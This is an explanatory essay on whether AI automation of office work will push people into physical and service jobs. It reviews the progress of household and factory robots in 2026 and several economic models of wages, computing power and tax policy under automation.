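Machines can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and people only 1. But the price of each thing depends on how much satisfaction one more unit adds, which is 10e^−K for goods and e^−L for human services, where K and L are the quantities of each. If L stays at 1 while K grows, another good becomes worth almost nothing to people, but an evening with a good singer is worth as much as before. Human services therefore take 9 percent of spending when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10.

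Trammell does not expect this to happen, because inventors keep coming up with new goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people bought cars and smartphones. AI would speed up this kind of invention. Human services also take up time that people could spend on something else. If machine entertainment became good enough, many people might turn down a free concert ticket.

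The market for art and performance is also small. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 percent of the US economy, and the sector's wages make up less than 0.6 percent. Spending on the sector could grow several times without replacing the income of displaced office workers. A few top entertainers could take most of the growth, while typical wages shrink as a share of the economy.

Imas answers that the relational sector is much broader than the arts and already employs nearly 50 million Americans, mostly in fields such as care, education and hospitality. But that figure is weak evidence that buyers will pay a premium for human work. Most nurses and teachers have jobs because no machine could do their work, so their customers haven't had to choose between a person and a machine. Waiters and hotel pianists are better evidence, since people still pay for them even though machines could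 be used instead. The argument also requires the gains from AI to reach many people. If the money goes mainly to those who own the machines, everyone else will have little to spend on one another's services.

If Imas is right, buyers' preference for work done by people would keep many people employed, but often as baristas and waiters rather than illustrators or copywriters. Serving jobs offer company and some pride in doing them well, but they usually pay little and allow little autonomy. That preference could therefore prevent mass unemployment and still leave many people with work they would call menial.

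## Why physical work has been harder to automate

Cleaners, cooks and waiters still have jobs partly because of buyers' preferences and partly because robots can't yet do most of their work. The fifth premise, that physical work stays with people, depends on how long robots remain unable to do it.

### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was "comparatively easy" to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. Other AI researchers, including Rodney Brooks and Marvin Minsky, made similar observations in the 1980s.

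The usual explanation is evolutionary. Natural selection has refined animals' ability to see, move and grasp over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is much more recent. Minsky added that people are least aware of what their minds do best. Someone who has learned long division can list the steps, but nobody can explain exactly how they catch a falling cup, so programmers had no rules to write down.

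This explains why hand-written programs failed, but not why machines that learn from examples still struggle. Recognising faces is an ancient skill too, and computers became good at it once they had enough photographs to learn from. A shortage of data may therefore be the bigger problem now. The internet supplied text for language models and pictures for image generators, but it holds little record of how people move their hands and what they feel with them.

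Figure, a Californian robot maker, is trying to fill this gap with a collection of human behaviour called Index. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, Index grows by about 35 minutes of human experience every second, equivalent to 2,100 people recording around the clock. But video shows where a hand goes without measuring how hard it squeezes. In Figure's *Project Go-Big*, a robot learned to navigate cluttered homes using only recordings of people, but touch hardly matters for that task.

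Mistakes are also more serious in the physical world, because a glass dropped by a robot is harder to fix than a chatbot's bad sentence. Rivière and Denain (2026) point out in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review of robots for the research group Epoch AI, that a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass. This is why robots that move around are much further ahead than robots that handle things.

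### Folding a shirt

A robot folding a shirt from a basket of clean laundry has to work out where the shirt ends and the next garment begins, although most of the shirt is hidden. It must then grip the fabric firmly enough to pull the shirt out without bringing a sock along. A memorised movement won't work because a shirt has no fixed shape, and Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* explains that cloth also has no single correct place to grasp. The robot may have to hold the shirt up to find the shoulders, turn a sleeve the right way out and lay the shirt flat. If a finger slips during the fold, the fabric bunches and the robot has to smooth it out again.

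People do much of this by touch. *Introducing Helix 02* describes Figure's newer robots, which have touch sensors in their fingertips and cameras in their palms. These should help when the hands block the view from the head.

To clear a table into a dishwasher, a robot has to separate stacked plates, hold wet glasses without dropping or crushing them, and pass things from one hand to the other. The racks allow an error of a few centimetres at most, and Figure's *Helix Loads the Dishwasher* says that every load is different.

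Small errors add up over a long task. If a robot folds a shirt in ten steps and each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, it completes the whole task only about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰). If it can detect a failed step and try it once more, each step succeeds 99.75 percent of the time and the whole task about 98 percent. Recovering from errors can matter more than avoiding them, but a retry works only if the first mistake hasn't broken anything.

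Robots made by Physical Intelligence fold 95 percent of T-shirts and shorts but only 75 percent of harder items such as jeans, according to Rivière and Denain. An inside-out T-shirt takes them about 20 times as long as it takes a person. But Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) argues that getting a robot to do even a simple task in a new place or with new objects is a bigger challenge than dexterity.

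### Paid work and demonstrations

A video of a robot folding a shirt doesn't show how many attempts failed or whether a person was steering. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten of the most-watched videos from robot makers in October. Only three, all from Figure, came with a clear statement that the robot was acting by itself.

Rivière and Denain looked for firmer evidence. The table shows what they found in February 2026.

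| Task | Success rate | Speed compared with a person | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking items in a warehouse | Over 99%, from interviews with roboticists | Close to human | Commercial use |
| Folding towels and napkins for businesses | 99% of towels passed inspection | About 60% of human speed on napkins | Commercial use |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | About 95% | 4 times slower | One-hour demonstration |
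| Loading a dishwasher | Not given | About 40% slower | Demonstration, without small cutlery |
| Folding jeans | 75% | At least 10 times slower | Laboratory tests |
| Taking out the rubbish | Not given | About 10 times slower | Trials of parts of the task, with some remote control |
| Cooking simple meals | No robot has done the whole task | 2.5 times slower for a sandwich | Demonstrations of single skills |

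Robots are in commercial use where companies can arrange the surroundings to suit them. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that handles anything from books to bags of sweets, works in an area without people and calls for a person when it can't manage an item. DYNA Robotics' machines folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, but towels are all similar, and a household robot would have to handle whatever the family owns.

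A robot can be useful even if it works slowly. One that takes three times as long as a person does nearly seven hours of human work if it runs for 20 hours a day. A household may not mind if the laundry takes all afternoon, as long as nobody has to supervise the robot.

In September 2026, Figure tested its household robots in 30 rented San Francisco Bay Area homes that they had never entered. The robots had to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels, chores they had practised elsewhere with different objects. To pass the tidying test, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, and a single safety intervention by a person counted as failure, as 腾讯科技 reports. The robots completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56 percent, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). An otherwise identical system that had not first learned from Index completed 9 percent.

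Figure ran the test itself and chose the three chores, so the result may overstate what its robots could do with a full list of housework. But the strict scoring leaves out some useful work, since a robot that put away 14 of 15 toys was counted as failing. If tidying succeeded at the average rate, the robot put each toy away correctly about 96 percent of the time. In one video, it missed its first grasp at an object and tried again from another angle. It took more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

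Homeowners can order another robot, 1X's NEO, for $20,000 or $499 a month. Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026) reports that NEO will arrive with basic autonomy and that owners can schedule remote help with harder tasks. Computerra's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) describes NEO more critically, as a robot controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

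If a robot like NEO could clean reliably, its price would be attractive, since an American household that pays a cleaner the average $175 every week spends about $760 a month. But an operator who steers the robot for the whole visit costs money too. Remote control also changes the meaning of the fifth premise, because the operator is still a person doing physical work but could be in another country, competing for the job with people who will accept much lower pay than a local cleaner.

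### Where the robots are

Makers shipped more than 38,000 humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to the research firm Counterpoint (Vedomosti, *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров*, 2026). Estimates differ widely. For the first half of the year, Counterpoint put worldwide shipments at 22,000, and another estimate put them at 19,100 (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026). A Chinese industry body put shipments from China alone at more than 40,000 for the same period (廖, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 2026).

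So far, few of these humanoid robots do the work that people hoped to hand over, such as washing up. Counterpoint estimates that more than 60 percent of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, education, research or data collection, and another 19 percent guided visitors and shoppers. Manufacturing took 13 percent and logistics 5 percent, according to 杨 (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*. Together, those two shares come to about 4,000 robots. *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (东方财富网, 2026) reports that most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots that serve people in parks, shops and other public places.

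Humanoid robots do some real factory work, though. During a ten-month pilot at BMW's plant in South Carolina in 2025, a humanoid made by Figure placed more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours. That is about 72 parts an hour, and the robot worked about three quarters of the hours a full-time employee would in ten months. Figure has since put 40 of its newer robots into the plant, according to the investment research firm Sacra.

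Humanoids are a tiny fraction of the world's robots. Salvador cites a count of five million industrial robots in 2025, most of which repeat one movement in a fixed place. Engineers build the production line around these robots, so they need little of the one-year-old's skill that Moravec wrote about.

### Driverless cars

Driverless taxis are the clearest case of a machine taking over a common physical job in public. A car has to see and steer but doesn't have to handle objects, so it avoids the hardest part of Moravec's problem. Waymo's cars give more than half a million paid rides a week on city streets. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than with comparable human drivers.

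Unusual situations still cause trouble for driverless cars. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction area on Route 101 in California (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Six days later the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere, its second such halt in the state that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It had offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

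A good average safety record didn't prevent the ban, because regulators also respond to repeated failures of one kind. Similarly, a household robot that hurt fewer people than human cleaners do could still lose its permit or its customers if it kept making a mistake that no human cleaner would make.

### A model of the gap

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) calculates how long physical work might outlast thinking work. In its example, AI automates thinking tasks after about 11.5 years and physical tasks after about 92.

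The model assumes that machines can take over a type of work once there is enough computing power to replace every hour people spend on it. Bara assumes that an hour of thinking takes 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations and an hour of physical work 10²¹. With a billion hours of work a year, automating the thinking takes 10²³ operations a year and automating the physical work takes 10³⁰. The supply of computing power starts at 10²² operations a year and grows by about 22 percent annually, so the time needed is

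years = ln(operations needed ÷ 10²²) ÷ 0.2.

For thinking tasks this is ln(10) ÷ 0.2, or 11.5 years, and for physical tasks it is ln(10⁸) ÷ 0.2, or 92.1 years. Each tenfold increase in the computing power required adds 11.5 years, so the gap of about 80 years follows from the assumption that physical work needs 10 million times as much computing power as thinking work.

Bara cites estimates of 10¹¹ to 10¹³ operations a second for reasoning and 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ for skilled movement, so movement could need anywhere from 100 to 10 million times as many. Bara uses the largest ratio. Bara also assumes a growth rate, and doubling every year would shorten the wait considerably.

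| Growth in computing power | Years until physical work is automated, if it needs 10 million times as much as thinking | Years if it needs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 22% a year | 92 | 35 |
| Doubling every year | 27 | 10 |

The starting figure may also be far too low. Bara cites an estimate of 10²² "FLOPS" for the world's AI computing power. That unit normally means operations per second, but the example uses 10²² operations per year. A year has about 32 million seconds, so if the estimate was per second, the supply is already about 3 × 10²⁹ operations a year, and physical work would follow in about six years even with the largest gap. The example also has an error in the other direction, because only 500,000 full-time employees work a billion hours in a year. Replacing 3 billion would need 6,000 times as much computing power, which adds more than 40 years at Bara's growth rate.

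Because the 92-year figure could change so much, it is an illustration and not a forecast. The model also leaves out robot hands, training data and factories, all of which could delay automation however much computing power there is.

### Decades or a few years

People who expect a long gap can point out that robots struggle to apply a skill in new surroundings. Rivière and Denain found that most demonstrations showed robots doing tasks they had trained for in a particular place, and that hardly any showed a robot transferring a skill to a new one. Building sites change every day, and every kitchen is different. Waymo's trouble with roadworks suggests that rare situations can limit a machine long after it has learned to handle the common ones.

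Brett Adcock, Figure's founder, wants humanoids to replace manual labour (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by Figure AI founder and CEO Brett Adcock*). He has a commercial interest in that goal, but Figure's recent results give better reason to think it is achievable. In February, Rivière and Denain saw no sign that Figure's tidying robot could work outside a controlled setting. Seven months later, Figure's robots passed more than half of their trials in strangers' homes. 爱范儿 also reports that performance improved predictably as Figure added more data on human behaviour, much as language models improved with more text. If that continues, companies can solve the shortage of data by spending more money.

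AI could speed up the automation of physical work by designing better robots and control software. How much it helps depends on whether simulation can replace practice with real objects. The robotics company Figure already trains one layer of its control software entirely in simulation, running more than 200,000 environments at once. But simulation works better for teaching robots to move around than to handle objects, because contact forces are hard to reproduce. Even with very capable AI, robots may therefore still need slow practice on real objects, such as folding thousands of shirts.

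Building enough robots would also take years. In early 2026, manufacturers were shipping humanoid robots at a rate of about 50,000 a year. If that number doubled every year, it would take 11 years to reach 100 million a year, roughly the output of the world's car industry. If it quadrupled every year, as it nearly did between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, it would take between five and six years. Cheaper machines designed for one job could spread faster, but even a perfect household robot would need several years to reach most homes.

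If the gap lasts for decades, the fifth premise holds for most of a working life, and someone who loses a writing job at 30 might do physical work until retirement. If it lasts five or ten years, retraining as a cleaner or a driver would be a poor choice, and the larger worry would be having no work at all. The evidence from 2026 fits a gap of many years better than an immediate end to physical jobs, but robots have improved too quickly at working in unfamiliar homes for anyone to count on several decades.

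### Which physical work goes first

Physical work is unlikely to be automated all at once, and machines took over much menial work long ago. Washing machines and dishwashers do the scrubbing people once did by hand, so the laundry and dishes in Maciejewska's complaint are mostly loading, unloading and folding. Robot vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers are already a $10 billion market. In remote mines, thousands of driverless trucks haul rock with little supervision.

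Skilled physical work may take longer to automate than some of this work. Rivière and Denain put assembling flat-pack furniture at an early research stage, and no robot has connected all the cables inside a computer case, where space is tight and the view is poor. An electrician does harder versions of both tasks, in buildings not designed for robots. Surgeons, dentists and plumbers also need both manual skill and knowledge. Some of the physical work that stays with people takes years to learn and pays well, and the United States is short of hundreds of thousands of skilled construction workers.

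## How automating thinking work could push people into physical work

If AI takes over most thinking work while physical work still needs people, displaced writers and salespeople could move into physical jobs. Their pay there would depend partly on how many others made the same move. Economists have built several models of this shift since 2025. In most of them, people still have work, but the models differ widely on what it pays and whether it is physical.

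### What comparative advantage promises

Poleg used comparative advantage to argue that machines will innovate while people clean, but the same principle can leave people with much better jobs. In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith imagines a fixed amount of computing power that could either give a patient an hour with an AI doctor, worth $1,000, or do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. An hour with a human doctor is worth $200. Together, the AI and the doctor produce $2,200 if the AI does the engineering and the doctor sees the patient. They produce less than $1,200 if the AI sees the patient, because anything else the doctor could do in that hour is worth less than $200.

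Because of comparative advantage, a doctor can keep her job even if AI is five times better at it. Everyone has a comparative advantage in something, but the principle doesn't determine whether that is medicine or cleaning.

Comparative advantage doesn't determine what the job will pay either. To replace the doctor's $200 of care, AI would need a fifth of the computing power, which could earn $400 in engineering, so she is the cheaper choice. If computing power then became so plentiful that the whole amount cost $500 instead of $2,000, a fifth of it would cost $100. The doctor would have to halve her fee to keep the patient, even though she would still have a comparative advantage in medicine.

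Smith's reply to this kind of objection is that computing power will never be free, because a society made rich by AI will keep finding valuable uses for it. That keeps the doctor's fee above zero, but wages could still be too low to buy food, as Barnett (2025) points out in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. *Why I'm worried about job loss* adds that Smith's argument doesn't settle how many jobs there will be or who will receive the gains.

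Smith's claim is more limited than his title. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that people might keep good jobs if AI faces limits that people do not, such as a shortage of computing power. Limits on energy and land are different because people need those too. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but once cars appeared, people found more profitable uses for the urban land under the stables and the time spent looking after the animals. Smith therefore favours laws that stop data centres from using too much of the land and energy people need.

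### Recipes and cooks

Comparative advantage does not predict where displaced workers will go. To address this, Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into an intelligence sector, where people can do all their work through a screen, and a physical sector, where the work needs a body in a particular place. The physical sector includes surgery, classroom teaching and arguing a case in court, so not all of its work is menial. Kording and Marinescu estimate that it employs about 30 percent of American workers, the proportion whose jobs require them to use their feet or legs.

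They assume that the two sectors are complements, so more of one makes the other more valuable. A meal needs both a recipe and a cook, and a thousand new recipes make a good cook more useful. If the sectors were substitutes, more of one would make the other less needed, as when a customer service bot replaces a visit to the bank.

In *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, a shorter account for the news site Transformer, Körding and Marinescu give the example of AI that improves restaurants' marketing and food purchasing. Each cook and waiter then serves more customers and wastes less food, which tends to raise their pay (the scale effect). But the people who used to do the marketing and purchasing now look for physical jobs, and the number of kitchens is limited. The extra workers get in one another's way, which tends to lower pay (the reallocation effect).

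One reader objected that restaurant marketing employs copywriters, designers and photographers, and asked whether they would now dig ditches. In the model, they do move to some kind of physical work. Whether this makes them poorer depends on which effect is stronger.

### A simple illustration

A much simpler model than Kording and Marinescu's, with invented numbers, shows how crowding can lower wages even as output rises. In it, an economy has 100 workers, who can each do physical or thinking work and switch freely between the two. AI can do only thinking work, and it adds the equivalent of A thinking workers.

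- Physical production: P = 10√(workers in physical jobs)
- Intelligence production: I = workers in thinking jobs + A
- Output: Y = the smaller of P and I

The square root represents crowding. The first 25 physical workers produce 50 units, and producing the next 50 takes another 75 workers. Each unit of output needs one unit of physical production and one of intelligence, so a surplus of either is useless.

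The workers therefore divide so that P equals I whenever possible. Without AI, about 38 do physical work and 62 do thinking work, and they produce about 62 units. Each worker earns what one more worker would add to output. The rest goes to the owners of AI and of physical capital, such as the kitchens.

| AI labour (A) | Workers in physical jobs | Output | Wage | Total wages | AI owners' income | Physical capital owners' income |
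|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38 | 62 | 0.45 | 45 | 0 | 17 |
| 50 | 68 | 82 | 0.38 | 38 | 19 | 26 |
| Just below 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.33 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Just above 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

As AI labour grows from 0 to 100, output rises by more than 60 percent but the wage falls by a quarter. AI competes directly with people who do thinking work, and they move to physical jobs until those jobs no longer pay more than thinking work.

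The wage then jumps to 0.50, higher than it was before AI. Just below 100 units of AI labour, raising output takes equal amounts of extra thinking and physical work. An extra worker adds 1 unit an hour by thinking but only 0.5 by physical work. They therefore have to spend a third of their time thinking and two thirds on physical work, which adds 0.33 units of output an hour. Above 100, AI provides more thinking than the economy can use, so an extra worker can spend all their time on physical work and add 0.5. Thinking work is now free, and people who do physical work, the only scarce kind, no longer have to share the value of what they produce with AI's owners.

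More kitchens would help wages too. If physical capital doubled by the time AI labour reached 100, the wage would be 0.45, the same as at the start. There would be twice as many kitchens for twice as much labour, counting people and AI together, so an extra worker would add as much output as before.

### Why wages rise and then fall

Kording and Marinescu's own equation is less rigid:

Y = [aP^ρ + (1 − a)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

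Y is the economy's output, P is physical production and I is intelligence production. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much physical production counts toward output. It is 0.2 in the baseline. The exponent ρ (rho) sets how easily the economy can replace one kind of production with the other.

Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ). In the baseline, ρ is −0.67, so the elasticity is 0.6. If intelligence becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to physical production, firms use only about 6 percent more of it relative to physical production. In the simple illustration, the elasticity is zero because neither kind of production can replace the other.

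When ρ is negative, extra intelligence adds less and less to output. If P and I both start at 1, output is 1. Raising I to 10 raises output to about 4.4, and raising I to 100 raises it to nearly 9, but output can't rise much above 11 however large I gets. Kording and Marinescu call this "intelligence saturation". If ρ were positive, output could grow without limit even if physical production stayed the same.

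In their main simulation, AI takes over a growing share of intelligence tasks while the amounts of AI and physical capital stay fixed. Solving the equations with the baseline values gives approximately this path, with output and wages set to 100 at the start.

| Intelligence tasks AI performs | Workers in the physical sector | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 100 | 100 |
| 30% | 60% | 392 | 134 |
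| 50% | 71% | 463 | 132 |
| 90% | 93% | 560 | 116 |
| 100% | 100% | 578 | 107 |

The size of the output gain means little, because it depends on how much AI Kording and Marinescu chose to put into the model. How the wage changes as automation increases is more informative. In the baseline, the wage rises as long as output grows by a larger percentage than the number of physical workers. Between no automation and 30 percent, output grows by a factor of 3.9 and the physical workforce by a factor of 3.3, so the wage rises. Between 50 percent and full automation, output grows by 25 percent but the physical workforce grows by 41 percent, so the wage falls.

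Output grows quickly at first because a large stock of AI takes over a few tasks and does far more of them than people did. The thinking tasks that people still do also become more valuable. This does not happen in the simple illustration, where AI competes equally with every thinking worker. Later the same stock of AI is spread across nearly all the tasks, so each newly automated one adds less, while people keep leaving for physical jobs.

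Good early results could therefore be misleading. Kording and Marinescu very roughly estimate that computers had automated 14 percent of intelligence tasks by 2018, which would put the economy on the rising part of the path.

The rise and fall in wages is only a possibility. Kording and Marinescu picked two of the model's values, including a, partly because they produce this shape. With a at 0.35 instead of 0.2, wages rise throughout. Nobody has measured how easily intelligence can replace physical production, so they took the elasticity of 0.6 from estimates of how easily machines replace workers in American factories. Wages end up higher than they started if the true figure is 0.5, and much lower if it is 0.9. Video calls that replace doctors' visits, or films that replace live theatre, would raise the elasticity.

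### Faster AI can be better for wages

The main simulation keeps the amount of AI fixed, which is hard to believe when companies are building data centres so quickly. Kording and Marinescu therefore also ran simulations in which the amount of AI keeps growing and AI takes over all intelligence tasks within five years.

| AI doubles every | Elasticity | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.6 | They rise quickly, then level off |
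| 24 months | 0.6 | They rise more slowly but do not fall |
| 24 months | 1.33 | They fall before full automation, then grow slowly without limit |

Doubling every six months multiplies the amount of AI by about 1,000 in five years, compared with less than six for doubling every two years. Automating a task sends the people who did it to look for other work, but more AI would then help them. Adding AI to tasks it already performs displaces few people and makes intelligence cheaper for everyone who still has a job. In a restaurant, for example, replacing the marketing staff with software sends them to the kitchen, and improving that software then brings the kitchen more customers.

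The last row of the table shows that the interests of present and future workers conflict. If intelligence can easily replace physical production, wages fall during the transition but can rise without limit afterwards. If it cannot, workers are safer during the transition, but their pay eventually stops growing unless the economy gets more physical capital or better technology.

### When computing power can replace anyone

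Kording and Marinescu assume that people keep a monopoly on physical work. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, drops this assumption and asks what happens in the long run if AI can do all valuable work, physical work included, given enough computing power. (He counts the energy for running machines as part of the computing power.)

In his model, wages converge to the cost of the computing power that could replace the worker. If $4 of computing power could do an hour of a gardener's work, no employer has a reason to pay the gardener more than $4 an hour. The gardener still earns something, because hiring a person frees computing power for other uses, but pay no longer rises with the economy.

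Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs more of to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can do without. Food, energy, deliveries and science are probably bottlenecks. His examples of supplementary work include literature, arts and crafts, design and hospitality. AI eventually takes over all the bottlenecks, but some supplementary work may stay with people. Machines could therefore grow the food and run the power stations while people write novels and look after hotel guests, which is nearly the opposite of what people fear.

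But the novelists would probably not be well paid. Firms would automate supplementary work if people's pay for it rose above the cost of the computing power needed to do it.

Comparative advantage does not guarantee people any of the bottleneck work. If AI did everything except grow food, the supply of everything else would keep growing while the supply of food stayed the same. Food prices would rise until it was profitable to use computing power for farming as well. Restrepo compares this to a large country trading with a tiny one. The large country makes both goods because its partner is too small to supply all it needs of either.

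People's share of total income shrinks towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations a second, so eight billion brains together perform up to about 10²⁸. If replacing a person takes as much computing power as a brain has, and the economy's computers reach 10³⁰ operations a second, wages would be less than 1 percent of total income. The owners of computers would receive nearly all the rest.

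A tiny share of a huge economy can still be a decent income. Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AI, because a group of workers could always separate from the wider economy and keep producing as they did before. If the wider economy paid them less than they could produce on their own, it would not be using their labour efficiently.

This argument works only if people need nothing scarce apart from their own skills. In the simple illustration, total wages fall from 45 to 33 because a fenced-off group would also need kitchens, whose owners can now earn more from them elsewhere. Wages and the kitchen owners' income combined rise from 62 to 67. Restrepo acknowledges that scarce land or energy could have the same effect. Workers are protected if they own some of the scarce resource, but may not be if they own only their labour.

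The transition could also be hard on workers. If computing power is the main limit on automation, AI takes over tasks gradually and workers have time to move. If the main limit is knowing how to automate a task, one new program could take it over almost at once. Workers can switch to tasks AI can't yet do, but when AI can do the last task a group of workers is capable of, their pay drops suddenly to the cost of the computing power needed for the same work. Meanwhile, workers whose skills AI has not yet matched could earn unusually high wages.

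### If people cannot move freely

Kording and Marinescu treat all workers as identical and let them change sectors freely, so everybody earns the same wage. In their model, a copywriter can immediately become a cook. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) is a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. Its model makes switching sectors difficult. It divides American workers into cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) and all others, such as construction, cleaning and driving.

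Between 2010 and 2019, only 19 percent of people who lost or left a cognitive job and then found another job moved outside the cognitive occupations. The figure was 10 percent for managers and professionals and 28 percent for sales and office workers. Korinek and colleagues included the difficulty of making this move in three scenarios for 2030. They made it harder in the two scenarios where AI displaces more people, since many would then be looking for new kinds of work at once.

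| Outcome in 2030 | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Cognitive employment, change since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Wage in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

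Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to these scenarios. Pay in physical jobs rises in all of them, because a richer economy needs more builders and drivers and few office workers can move into those jobs. The barriers that keep office workers out protect the builders' pay but leave many office workers unemployed. The sixth premise of the fear, that displaced workers move into menial physical work, would then be false for many people, though they would hardly be better off.

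How fast pay adjusts also matters. If cognitive wages could fall freely in the extreme scenario, they would drop by 42 percent, and unemployment among cognitive workers would be only 2.6 percent. Most would keep working in their own field at the lower pay.

The gains in physical jobs might not last. Korinek and colleagues expect that, in the long run, enough people will move into them to make pay in the two groups equal again.

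Moving into physical work may also hurt workers more than Korinek and colleagues assume. In their model, an office worker who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's wage, but in practice they would start on an apprentice's wage. Kording and Marinescu's definition of physical work causes a similar problem because it is broad enough to include surgery and teaching. Those jobs may be well protected from AI, but a displaced illustrator cannot take up surgery. Most newcomers could only get physical jobs that need little training, so crowding could lower pay for cleaners and kitchen staff while surgeons' pay rises.

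### If the economy builds more kitchens

Kording and Marinescu keep the amount of physical capital fixed in their simulations. But if many people want kitchen jobs and the restaurants are full, investors have a reason to open more. Doubling the physical capital in the simulations makes wages rise faster at first and reach a higher peak.

In Korinek and colleagues' model, investment responds to profits, and how fast it responds determines whether the average wage rises or falls. In the extreme scenario, if a 1 percent rise in the return from renting out capital leads investors to supply only 1 percent more capital, the average wage in 2030 is 9 percent lower than it would be without AI. If investors supply 3 percent more, the central assumption, the average wage is 10 percent higher. If they supply as much capital as anyone wants at the old price, it is 30 percent higher.

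They chose a fairly high central figure because companies can build computing capacity in a year or two. But their model has only one kind of capital, so a data centre counts the same as a restaurant. Kording and Marinescu worry that computing capacity could grow quickly while buildings and equipment lag behind. Large American manufacturing projects take more than two years to build on average, according to their Transformer article, so a lower figure may be more realistic for the places where displaced workers would look for jobs.

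### If robots catch up

Kording and Marinescu justify treating physical work as done by humans by comparing how fast the prices of robots and AI fall. The price of the average industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025. The price of a given task done by AI halves about every six months, so it falls by the same proportion in about 14 months. But robots' prices matter less than what robots can do, and robots have recently become much better at working in unfamiliar homes. A commenter on the Transformer article also pointed out that AI could design robots and the factories that make them.

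If robots learn some physical jobs, Kording and Marinescu would shrink the "human domain" to the work machines still cannot do profitably. The model would work the same way, but more people would crowd into fewer jobs. If machines could do everything profitably, wages in the model would fall to zero. Kording and Marinescu think this unlikely because complex robots are expensive and governments could regulate them.

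Barnett takes the possibility more seriously. He treats AI that can do all work as a huge increase in the supply of labour. In the standard equation he uses, wages fall by 60 percent if workers receive 60 percent of income and the supply of labour grows tenfold without more capital or better technology. If capital also grows tenfold, wages don't change.

Barnett expects AI to also speed up invention, which could keep wages rising for many years. But he thinks invention must eventually slow down, and that scarce land and energy will then push wages down. His personal guess, which doesn't come from a model, is that wages have a one in three chance of falling below what a person needs to survive within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. He adds that people could still live well on dividends or government payments.

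### What governments could do

Kording and Marinescu recommend slowing automation and using the time to build physical capital, for example by subsidising investment in construction and hospitality. They also suggest taxing online substitutes for in-person services while automation is under way. This would protect physical workers' pay but reduce output. They are wary of a general tax on AI because it would discourage firms from using more AI in tasks it already does, as well as from replacing workers. Using more AI in those tasks raises wages.

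They also give governments something to watch. In their model, automation can lower wages only if the intelligence sector's share of employment is falling. (Their Transformer article accidentally has this the wrong way round.)

In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) conclude that the best tax policy reverses at a certain point. Their model has thinking workers, manual workers, AI and traditional capital such as buildings and machinery. They assume that AI lowers thinking workers' pay relative to manual workers' and that traditional capital raises it.

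As long as thinking workers earn more than manual workers, a government can tax them and give the money to manual workers. If the tax is too high, thinking workers will do less and settle for a manual worker's income. AI reduces this problem by narrowing the pay gap, so the best policy is to subsidise AI and thinking work and to tax traditional capital.

In the model by Growiec and colleagues, once AI has made manual work the better option, the government wants to help thinking workers instead. AI widens the gap between them and manual workers, so the government should then tax AI and subsidise traditional capital and manual work. Growiec and colleagues describe the turning point as the moment when thinking workers start to consider manual jobs. Each person in the model is permanently one type of worker, so although it shows when people would want to move, it doesn't show how many could.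 It also gives no date for the turning point and no tax rates.

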